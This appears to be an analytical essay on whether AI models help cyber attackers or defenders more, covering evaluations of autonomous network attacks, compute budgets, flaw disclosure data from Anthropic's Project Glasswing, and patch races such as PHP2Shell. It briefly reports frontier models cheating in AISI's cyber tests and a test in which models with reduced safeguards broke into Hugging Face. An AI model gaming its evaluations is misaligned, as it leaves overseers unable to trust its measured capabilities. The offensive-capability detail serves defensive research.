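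OpenAI's main prediction is that attackers will catch up. The company would profit if more defenders bought its products, but the prediction fits the evaluators' measurements. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra for release at the start of September. If open-weight models stayed six or seven months behind, one as good at hacking as Astra would appear around March or April 2027.

A model can also do harm when attackers have no access to it. The blueprint acknowledges that, for an internal test, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models that broke into Hugging Face. A head start lets the developer help defenders first, but it also leaves the most capable hacking system in the world inside a company that may fail to contain it.

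### The weaknesses in cryptography

The clearest recent case of a head start is in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet traffic private. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods. They didn't name the affected algorithms.

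Post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to resist quantum computers, already offers a remedy. It relies on different mathematics that doesn't have these weaknesses. Both companies had planned to finish moving their systems to it several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

Well-resourced developers found a danger first, and defenders can now act before attackers have the details, as a head start is supposed to allow. But attackers didn't have the unreleased models, so this is evidence for privileged access rather than equal access.

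Two companies also made the discovery separately, which suggests that others could too. Both point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Withholding the methods should slow others down, but they now know from the announcement that there is something to find. If open-weight models reached the same ability six or seven months after the announcement, they would do so around the middle of 2027, just as Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own move. Organizations with fewer engineers will probably take longer to move. The six-to-seven-month estimate is rough because nobody has measured how far open-weight models lag in cryptographic research.

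Anthropic had made the opposite choice about secrecy in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so attackers gained little from publication, and researchers could learn from the attacks before choosing new standards. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the move to new methods was already under way.

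The urgency of the December findings is less clear. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two US government notices from December 2. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the attacks are difficult now and will become easier.

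Anderson's worry about intelligence agencies applies here too, since the NSA both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. It urged people to change their systems, which it probably wouldn't have done if it planned to keep the weaknesses for its own use. But it could still exploit those weaknesses against anyone slow to switch.

Switching also can't protect encrypted messages that a spy has already copied. Those copies keep their old encryption however well the owner protects new messages. The ability needed to break them therefore stays fixed, and attackers can wait until they have it.

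### When the head start ends

A defender's head start can have a lasting benefit because flaws fixed before attackers get the same AI model stay fixed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers who find 100 of a program's 1,000 flaws can expect 90 of them to be zero-days if the defender has already fixed 100, but only 10 if the defender has fixed 900.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* lists two advantages for defenders: they can give AI agents their source code, and they can use the best models first. Only the first is likely to last once attackers have equally good models, and it may be worth less than it seems. In the XBOW tests that Johnson describes, GPT-5.5 found more flaws without a program's source code than the older GPT-5 did with it.

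Defenders' other remaining advantage is that they can pay for more searching and repairs. OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to a recent effort to secure its own systems, and they resolved 53 urgent or high-priority problems on the first day. A regional hospital network with two IT workers could have the same model and still take months to fix that many.

Each new model could give defenders another head start, as the performance effect predicts, but repairs would then have to keep pace with releases. If defenders get each model six months before attackers, a company that needs five months to find, fix and update everything is ready in time. A company that needs eight months is exposed for two, and if new models arrive every six months, it falls further behind with each one.

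## Whether extra compute helps defense as much as attack

The clearest evidence on what extra computing power can achieve comes from AISI's simulated corporate network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over the network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

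Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that no model completed the attack on the network with a budget below 30 million tokens. The same models would have looked incapable of the attack if they had been tested only with smaller budgets.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the network in three of ten attempts, and that a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in six. The newer version also completed a simulated industrial control system that the first version had failed to complete. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations, but GPT-5.5 was generally available, as Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. In July,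 the open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts in the joint test by CAISI and AISI. An ability that only a few organizations had in April was therefore available to anyone about three months later, in a less reliable form.

The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones because the model starts with access, nobody tries to stop the attack, and alarms have no consequences. On a defended network, an attacker who uses more tokens may also take more actions that defenders could notice. The scores may also be somewhat too high, because models sometimes cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

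### Security as "proof of work"

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the technology writer Drew Breunig generalized from the April results. He argued that to secure a system, defenders must use more tokens finding its flaws than attackers will use exploiting them.

"Proof of work" is a term from cryptocurrency. Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that meets a mathematical condition. They can find one only by guessing, so whoever can afford the most guesses usually wins. Breunig thinks security is starting to work the same way: "You don't get points for being clever. You win by paying more." He suggests that companies add a third stage to software development, after writing and reviewing the code, in which AI looks for ways to break in until the budget runs out.

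If Breunig is right, larger resources would help defenders a great deal, and a company wouldn't have to match its attackers' total resources. He expects the market value of an exploit to determine how much a company must spend on security, since an attacker has no reason to spend $200,000 looking for a flaw worth $100,000.

Breunig puts the cost of each Mythos Preview attempt at $12,500. With three successes in ten attempts, each success costs about $42,000. A gang might pay that to attack a company that could afford a $1 million ransom, but not to attack a small shop.

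The true cost was probably much lower. Breunig's figure works out at $125 per million tokens, while AISI's figure of $85 for a run with Opus 4.6 works out at less than $1 per million. If Mythos Preview had cost the same as Opus 4.6, each success would have cost about $280, and attacking the corner shop might be worthwhile. Mythos Preview is stronger and may well cost more to run, so $280 is best treated as a low estimate and $42,000 as a high one.

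Breunig also wrote that none of the models showed diminishing returns at 100 million tokens. They were still improving, but AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the same log-linear pattern that AISI found in earlier tests on simulated networks. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens therefore improves performance about as much as going from 5 million to 10 million, but the added tokens cost ten times as much.

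His conclusion also goes beyond what AISI tested. AISI planted weaknesses in the simulated network, so the test measured how well a model could find and use them. A company searching its own carefully written software has to find flaws that nobody planted, and it may eventually run out of flaws the model can find.

### Model quality as a limit

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, made that objection on his blog under the name antirez. A miner who keeps guessing will eventually succeed, but repeatedly running the same model on the same code will eventually exhaust the useful lines of investigation it can produce. After that, further runs achieve nothing because the model's intelligence is the limit.

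His example is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that arises only when several errors combine. The weaker models he tried sometimes reported one of the errors, but without understanding how it could cause harm. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, because they made fewer false claims but still couldn't see how the errors fit together. He credits Mythos Preview with understanding the flaw, and concludes that "better models, and faster access to such models, will win."

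Breunig and Sanfilippo could each be right about different flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a model can find 80 of them, each with a 2% chance per run. On average, one run finds 1.6 flaws, 100 runs find about 69, and 1,000 runs find essentially all 80. Whoever pays for more runs finds more flaws until all 80 are found, but only a better model can find the other 20.

Sanfilippo was arguing that access to the best models matters. But when both sides have the same model, the limit he describes helps the richer side, because attackers can't find the last 20 flaws either. Until a better model comes out, a defender who pays for 1,000 runs and repairs all 80 flaws is safe, however much attackers spend. Without such a limit, the defender would have to outspend attackers indefinitely.

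Evidence suggests that a larger budget can only partly make up for a weaker model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, reports that performance stops improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models trained with more compute score higher at any budget. A model trained with a tenth as much compute as another needed about 25 times as much inference compute to match it. In AISI's simulated network, the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining such a long task.

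Skilled users may be able to make up for some of a weaker model's disadvantage. Schneier cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well as Mythos Preview when its user gave it more guidance. Sanfilippo distrusts such results because a weak model can name a real error by luck. If the results hold up, large defenders would benefit because they employ more experts than most gangs, but so would a skilled attacker who can't get the best model.

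### Finding flaws before release

A defender could use extra compute for at least three jobs: finding flaws before software is released, detecting intruders, and repairing flaws. It might help some of these jobs more than others. One reason, AISI suggests, is that more compute seems to help most when a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes, as in programming and mathematics. It may help less when feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. On a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

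A model searching for flaws gets good feedback because it can try an attack and see whether it works. The task is also much the same for attackers and defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders should run AI attackers against their own systems to predict how real attackers would get in. AISI's results on attack are therefore fairly good evidence about the defensive search for flaws.

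AISI staff used AI to search their own systems for security problems and found several real ones in two weeks, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The exercise shows that AI can do this work, but not how much more a richer defender would find, because it didn't compare different budgets.

A bigger budget helps a defender most when it is divided sensibly among attempts. AISI and the security company Irregular looked at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget for each attempt is too small for the model to finish. It falls as that budget grows, but eventually rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A rich defender may therefore do better to stop an attempt at some point and start a new one.

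Finding a possible flaw is also only the first expense. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) separates the cost of dealing with a flaw into five parts: generating candidates, confirming which are real, showing what harm they could do, preparing a repair, and getting the software's maintainers to review it. It argues that AI helps defenders if it makes this whole process cheaper. Suppose a model produces 1,000 possible flaws for $1,000, and an engineer needs an hour at $100 to review each one. The total cost is $101,000, and cutting the model's cost by 90% would reduce that total by less than 1%. The saving would be much larger if the model could test its own findings and discard the false ones.

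### Detecting intruders

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared attack and defense by testing the same models on both. The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. The defense test was Boss of the SOC, a competition named after security operations centers, where companies watch for intruders. The model receives logs from a fictional company that has suffered two attacks, one on its website and one with ransomware. It can search the logs and look up outside information to answer 31 questions, worth 10,300 points in total. Each model attempted every puzzle and question three times.

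On the hacking puzzles, raising the spending limit for DeepSeek's V4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased its success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%. In the log investigation, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Those two comparisons cover different ranges of spending. For a fairer comparison, Kassianik and colleagues also calculated what several models would have scored if every attempt had stopped at $0.80. The table shows how many percentage points the models gained when they could spend more.

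| Model | Gain on hacking puzzles | Gain on log investigation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

Two of the three models gained much more on attack, but GPT-5.5 gained more on defense. The difference is partly due to how much room each model had to improve. At $0.80, GPT-5.5 had already solved 91.5% of the attack puzzles, and Opus 4.8 had already earned 91.3% of the defense points. V4 Flash had plenty of room to improve on both tests, so it provides the best evidence that extra money helps attack more.

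That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a higher limit doesn't always lead to more spending. V4 Flash's defensive attempts cost a total of $43.50 with the $2.10 limit and $39.29 with the $4.20 limit, even though it made 11% more searches and other tool calls with the higher one. A separate limit on the number of messages may have held its spending down, since it ended 14 of the 93 attempts, up from 8 with the lower spending limit. The test therefore shows that a larger allowance didn't help this model, but not what twice as much work would have achieved.

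The models' skill at searching mattered more. Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with 603 tool calls, while V4 Flash scored 73.0% with 4,450. Kassianik and colleagues found that extra money often paid for more searches after a model had already missed the important evidence. Sanfilippo's view seems more accurate than Breunig's on this kind of task.

Extra spending had diminishing returns on attack too. With the $0.80 limit, V4 Flash cost about $1 per puzzle solved. The additional puzzles it solved with the higher limit cost about $4.60 each.

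The defensive test has other limits. It uses a single set of logs, which has been public since 2017, and some models seem to have learned the answers in training. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each earned about half the points without seeing any logs. For 23 of the 31 questions, the model also received context from earlier answers. And because the questions are about attacks the company already knows about, they don't test whether a model can notice an intruder.

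Refusals also distort attack scores because they count as failures. Claude Fable 5 refused every puzzle and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%. It scored 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Other conditions may have changed between runs, but the difference suggests that OpenAI's approval can matter more than money. Refusals don't explain the results for V4 Flash, which never refused.

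Compute could still help detection in a way this experiment didn't measure. Kassianik and colleagues varied how much compute a model could use on one question, but a company could use its compute to investigate more alerts. Saxe's proposal to have tens of thousands of AI agents watch a network would use compute this way. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 alerts a month and its staff have time to investigate 1,000. If AI can investigate all of them, the bank may catch intruders it would have missed, even if each investigation is no better than before. But if the AI wrongly reports 1% of harmless alerts as attacks, the staff will get about 1,000 false alarms a month, enough to fill all the time they have for investigations.

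### How attackers respond to AI defenses

*The Adversarial Discount*, the theoretical model from May 2026, includes an attacker who can react to the defender, which an attacker recorded in old logs can't do. In the model, the attacker's AI makes attacks more powerful and also weakens the defender's AI, for example by evading detection or flooding the defender with alerts.

The chance of a breach is

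qh / (qh + (1 − q)(1 + δds)),

where q is the chance when neither side uses AI, h is how much AI strengthens the attack, d is how much AI the defender deploys, δ is how effective that AI is, and s is how well the defender can pick up signs of an attack. When the attacker uses more AI, h rises and δ falls.

Suppose that q is 20% and s is 1, and that the attacker's AI doubles h from 1 to 2 and halves δ from 1 to 0.5. The table shows the results for different amounts of defensive AI.

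| Defensive AI (d) | Chance of breach without attacker's AI | Chance of breach with attacker's AI | Attacker's gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 33% | 13 points |
| 0.5 | 14% | 29% | 14 points |
| 10 | 2.2% | 7.7% | 5.5 points |
| 20 | 1.2% | 4.3% | 3.2 points |

In every row, more defensive AI lowers the chance of a breach. A small amount also makes AI slightly more valuable to the attacker, whose gain from using it rises from 13 points to 14. With a lot of defensive AI, the attacker gains less because attacks rarely succeed even with AI. The paper finds the same pattern when both sides choose how much to invest. If the wearing-down effect is moderately strong, the attacker's best response as defense increases is to buy more AI at first and then less.

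As the defender adds AI, one more unit helps the defender less and less compared with how much one more unit would help the attacker. A rich defender can therefore keep improving its protection, but each improvement uses a larger share of its resource advantage than the last.

Cheaper AI also helps the defender less than we might expect. If the defender buys the amount of AI that is best for it, and the attacker's AI stays the same, the chance of a breach is proportional to the square root of the price of defensive AI, so that price would have to fall to a quarter to halve the chance. Under equal access, the attacker's AI would probably become cheaper too, which would cancel some of the benefit.

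Defenders could use AI to attack their own systems and fix the flaws it finds. *The Adversarial Discount* argues that this would reduce the attacker's advantage but not remove it. Attackers can change tactics immediately, while defenders have to make changes that don't interrupt the service or break other software.

In this model, connecting signs of an attack across systems offsets the burden of having many systems to defend. For example, a strange login and a large download might each look harmless alone but suspicious together. An attacker who moves through many systems leaves more of these signs, so a defender who can connect them may also push attackers toward simpler and less powerful attacks. This ability wouldn't necessarily deter a state that badly wants to get into a particular network.

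Extra compute could help defenders if it lets them analyze signs of attack from many systems at once. A fixed number of staff have less time for each system as a company's network grows. AI agents could ease that problem if the company can afford to add more of them as the network grows. But the model's conclusions depend on how much AI weakens defenses, which the paper doesn't measure.

### Repairing flaws

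In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested the same AI systems on attack and repair, using 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory. An attack succeeded if it triggered the flaw, and a repair succeeded if the program could still be built and the attack no longer worked.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
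| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

With the same software tools, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks than the older GPT-5.3-Codex, but only three more repairs. The older model had failed to repair 34 flaws, so there was room for a larger gain. At least in this comparison, a better model helped attackers much more than defenders.

Heldt and colleagues also tested seven AI systems in five software environments whose flaws had no published solutions. Repairs scored higher than attacks in two environments and lower in three. In two of those three, no system earned any credit for repair. The comparison is somewhat unfair to defenders, because only repairs had to keep the software working.

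Each system had three hours per task, so the experiment didn't test whether a larger budget would have produced better repairs. Hints about where to look in the code raised the average repair score in three environments and made no difference in the other two. A defender's knowledge of its own code may therefore give it an advantage that it couldn't get from extra tokens alone.

A repair can also block one attack and leave another open. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 periods during defensive work in which the original attack had stopped working. A different attack succeeded in 92 of them, or 18%. Many of these periods came from the same sessions, and some of the repairs were unfinished, so this isn't a failure rate for finished patches. Still, it suggests that defenders could make good use of extra compute by continuing to attack their own repairs before releasing them.

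It is harder to check that a repair does no damage. *Cybersecurity AI* reports contests between AI agents in which 46 teams each had 15 minutes. Thirteen teams broke into their opponent's machine, and 25 repaired at least one flaw. But only 11 of those 25 kept their service fully available, and only seven of the 11 also kept intruders out. The defenders had full control of their machines, while the attackers started with only an address. In a real company, a repair might also disrupt software or customers that no test covers.

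### What more money can buy

The evidence is strongest for finding flaws, where money can buy more searching, up to the limit of what the model can find. For detection, money can probably buy investigations of more alerts, but there is little sign that it makes each investigation much better. For repair, it can buy more draft patches and more attempts to break them. We don't know whether it also makes the patches better, because neither study of repair varied the budget.

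Slow repairs reduce the value of a resource advantage, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Suppose a company takes ten days to find a flaw and ten more to repair it. If extra compute makes finding 100 times faster, the total falls from 20 days to just over 10, and more compute for searching can hardly reduce it further. An attacker can use the same flaw without waiting for a repair, although on a defended network he still has to avoid being noticed.

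## Whether flaws that are found get fixed in time

A software flaw has to go through six stages before users are safe from it:

1. **Find:** someone spots a possible flaw.
2. **Confirm:** someone checks that it is real and judges how serious it is.
3. **Report:** the finder tells the people who maintain the software.
4. **Write a patch:** the maintainers change the code and test the change.
5. **Release:** they publish the patch.
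6. **Install:** each user updates their own copy.

Extra compute speeds up the first stage, finding flaws, the most. People still do much of the work in the later stages, and a delay at any of them leaves users exposed. Suppose a project receives 20 reports a week and can patch three. If AI doubles the number of reports but the project still patches only three, its backlog grows by 37 a week instead of 17.

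### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got early access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own and open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations at launch and to about 150 more in June. It didn't release the model to the public, so the project tests privileged access.

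In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May 22 update, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. It didn't say how many of these the partners had fixed.

Anthropic published much more about its own search of open-source software. The table compares the totals for May and November. The May totals come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and the May update. The November totals come from Anthropic (2026) and include flaws that other Claude models found.

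| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

Over 23 weeks, the share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Reports grew by about 149 a week, and patches by about 23 a week.

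In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic was also probably missing some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them. Finally, maintainers were overloaded. Several told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

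The first reason can't explain the November figures. By then, maintainers had had more than 90 days to deal with every flaw reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch. Duplicate reports and missed patches could account for some of the unpatched flaws, but overload is probably a large part of the explanation.

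Confirming flaws is slow too. By November, outside security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and judged 94% of them real. Maintainers had received only 1,862 reviewed reports. Anthropic sent them another 3,225 without this review, sometimes because they had asked for them. Those reports may include false alarms, so maintainers have to confirm the flaws as well as fix them.

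### Doubts about the figures

In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches, that there was "something fishy about the data," and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Some secrecy is normal, since the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but it makes the totals hard to check.

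VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, tried to check Anthropic's figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard of totals with its ledger, a public list of the individual flaws it has reported or plans to report. Nearly five months after the launch, the dashboard showed 421 flaws as patched, while the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. The ledger had 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's figure that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real.

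The definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explain some of this. An entry can count as withdrawn because someone edited its details and created a new entry, so a withdrawal doesn't always mean a false alarm. The ledger also omits a flaw's identity until its disclosure window closes, often weeks after the patch, so it may list some patched flaws only as reported. Anthropic doesn't say whether this accounts for the gap between 421 and 202.

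By November, the ledger had grown to 7,349 entries, more than the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. The ledger is larger because it includes flaws that Anthropic has yet to report and keeps withdrawn and duplicate entries. But Garrity was right to be wary of the totals, because Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws that month after discovering that many were duplicates of its other findings.

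The 94% of findings that Anthropic counts as real also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code.

Garrity also doubted how severe the flaws were. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's outside firms agreed with Claude much more often, giving exactly the same rating to 88% of the 1,868 flaws that Anthropic compared. But those flaws were all on the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious ones, so the comparison probably leaves out many that the firms had downgraded.

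The May figures have less of that problem. By then, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 91% to be real, but only 62% to be high or critical. Together with the maintainers' ratings, this suggests that between half and two-thirds of the flaws the model rates as serious really are. That would still leave more than 3,000 serious flaws among the 6,202 it had reported finding by May.

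These doubts lower the likely number of important discoveries, but the repair problem remains. If the ledger's lower count of fixed flaws was correct, repairs were even further behind than the dashboard showed.

Delay also gives others time to find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 cases in which maintainers had released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw. In one case that VulnCheck described in June, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Attackers with good models could also find the same flaws while those flaws are awaiting review.

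### Flaws at the largest firms

The results for large companies look much better. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used public records to compare 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's rules had barred the Chinese firms from its models since before Mythos Preview existed. The data cover the six months on either side of the launch.

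The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. It treats any increase in disclosures at Chinese firms as what would have happened at Glasswing firms without the project, and attributes only the additional increase at Glasswing firms to the project. Mosk measured proportional increases because a Glasswing firm typically discloses far more flaws than a Chinese firm.

Disclosures by Glasswing firms grew about 2.2-fold relative to Chinese firms. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month, and the estimate implies about 36 more a month. Disclosures of flaws that could do the most damage grew about 2.5-fold. Mosk found no effect when he ran the same test as if the launch had happened a year earlier, which suggests that the two groups' disclosures weren't already diverging.

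The increase also doesn't seem to come from the release of a backlog of old reports. At the Glasswing firms, the median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, whereas flaws from a backlog would have waited a long time.

Finding more flaws didn't measurably slow repairs. Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that reports flaws to software companies and notes when each one releases a fix. Relative to other firms, Glasswing firms took no longer than before to release fixes, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The distributors that package Linux software for users still passed on fixes for Glasswing firms' flaws in a median of one day.

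Fixing flaws as fast as before can still be slow, since Glasswing firms had fixed only 28% of the flaws in these records within 90 days of the report before the launch. The measures also cover only flaws that a company has fixed and disclosed, so a company that fixed 50 flaws promptly and left 500 unfixed would appear to be keeping up.

There may well be such a backlog. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, the firms would need almost two years to disclose the 10,000 flaws that Glasswing partners found in the first month. This comparison is rough, because about 50 partners found those flaws and some of the flaws may never become public. But it suggests that the companies could have many more flaws to fix than the public record shows.

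The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, a drop equal to about two-thirds of the earlier 1.4% rate. But of the flaws that Glasswing firms disclosed each month, attackers still exploited about 6.5 within three months, about as many as before the launch.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even when the number they exploit doesn't. If a company discloses 100 flaws and attackers exploit two, the share is 2%. If the company then discloses another 100 that attackers never exploit, the share falls to 1%. With 2.2 times as many disclosures and the same number of exploited flaws, the share would fall by about 55%, which is most of the decline that Mosk found.

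The study provides some evidence against the fear that publishing more flaws would give attackers many more opportunities, but it doesn't show that Glasswing reduced attacks. The data rule out a doubling of attacks, but attacks are too rare for them to exclude a moderate rise or fall. Mosk calls the decline in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established."

### How far to trust the comparison

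Chinese firms differ from Glasswing firms in ways that could affect the results. Five firms, including the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, accounted for about two-thirds of the Chinese flaws. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what they share abroad. Mosk found no sign that the rules or their enforcement changed around the launch, but a change would have distorted the results. He also tried adding Russian firms, but the nine in his sample had only 10 flaws in the main period, so we can learn almost nothing from them.

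The comparison is weakest for attacks. Attackers exploit Chinese products about as often as most others, but the first public evidence appears a median of 175 days after disclosure, compared with the day of disclosure for Glasswing firms. A one-month window therefore misses most attacks on Chinese products. In the main period, only eight flaws in Chinese products had evidence of exploitation within three months, compared with 59 at Glasswing firms.

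Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China. In this comparison, disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the statistical evidence was weaker. The shorter period may partly explain this, since the comparison stops in May, before some of the 26 may have gained access. The effect relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later.

Six months may also be too short to see fewer attacks. Before the project started, attackers had probably already developed many of the exploits they used in the summer. If defenders are now removing flaws that attackers would have found next year, the benefit hasn't shown up yet.

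A count of disclosures also depends on how companies report flaws. A company could start publishing flaws it used to fix quietly, and its count would rise even if it found no more than before. Epoch AI, which measured a similar increase at 21 large organizations, warns that easier discovery may not explain the whole increase.

The clearest sign of new discoveries in Mosk's data is that flaws credited to the companies' own teams rose from about four to 32 a month per firm. That rise accounts for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outside researchers, who Mosk says had no access to Mythos Preview, roughly tripled, so some of the growth may come from public AI tools or greater interest in these companies' software.

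The project may also have helped companies that weren't part of it. Compared with researchers without that background, those who had specialized in Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software outside China. The decline at Glasswing firms may have started before the launch, but competition from AI still seems to have moved some researchers to companies that needed them more.

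All of this is evidence about privileged access. The Chinese firms had AI, but GLM-5.2, one of their best models, scored 21.4 on a test of exploiting flaws, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Attackers didn't have Mythos Preview either. If they had also got it in April, they could have searched the same products, and the number of exploited flaws might have changed.

### Between the patch and the attack

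When a patch is released, attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what changed, then attack anyone who hasn't yet updated. Anthropic wrote in June that a large share of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

Defenders can have very little time to install a patch before attacks begin, as happened with a flaw in the website software WordPress. A security company found the flaw using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in a search that took about ten hours and $25 of compute, according to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026). WordPress released a patch on July 17. Attacks began about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

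Suppose half of the unpatched websites install a patch each day. About 96% are still vulnerable after 90 minutes, but fewer than 1% are after a week. An attacker who needs a week to build an exploit therefore has few targets left, while one who needs 90 minutes can choose from almost all of the sites. Defenders can close this gap by installing patches faster, but not by finding flaws faster.

### PHP2Shell

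In October, the same race put a much larger part of the web at risk. "PHP2Shell" is a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a website's server without logging in. They had been in the language for more than a decade (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*).

Some of the delay came after a flaw had been found. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), one of the flaws dates back to a 2024 security audit. PHP's security team makes decisions by consensus, and it couldn't agree on a repair. The options risked breaking existing websites, creating new ways to crash them, or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. At the time, nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work stalled and restarted for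 months.

AI changed how urgent the problem looked. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, of the PHP Foundation, explains that the security firm Calif audited PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program, and built a working exploit. The flaws drew serious attention in August, and the patches came out on October 21. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, reports that the foundation called the earlier delay "a structural failure" and asked companies that depend on PHP to help pay for its security.

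The people preparing the patches had agreed to keep the flaws secret until the release, but details leaked. The foundation also accused Chainguard, a company that distributes software packages, of shipping the fixes early. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) disputes those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. An early fix protects the customers who receive it, but it can also help attackers find the flaws before other users get the fix.

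At least one person seems to have had an exploit before the patches came out. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon traced an attempted attack to October 17, four days before the patches, and that widespread attempts began soon after their release. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports a suspicious request to the company's decoy servers about 16 hours before the patches. The decoys could record attempts but not successful attacks, so they don't show how many real websites attackers broke into.

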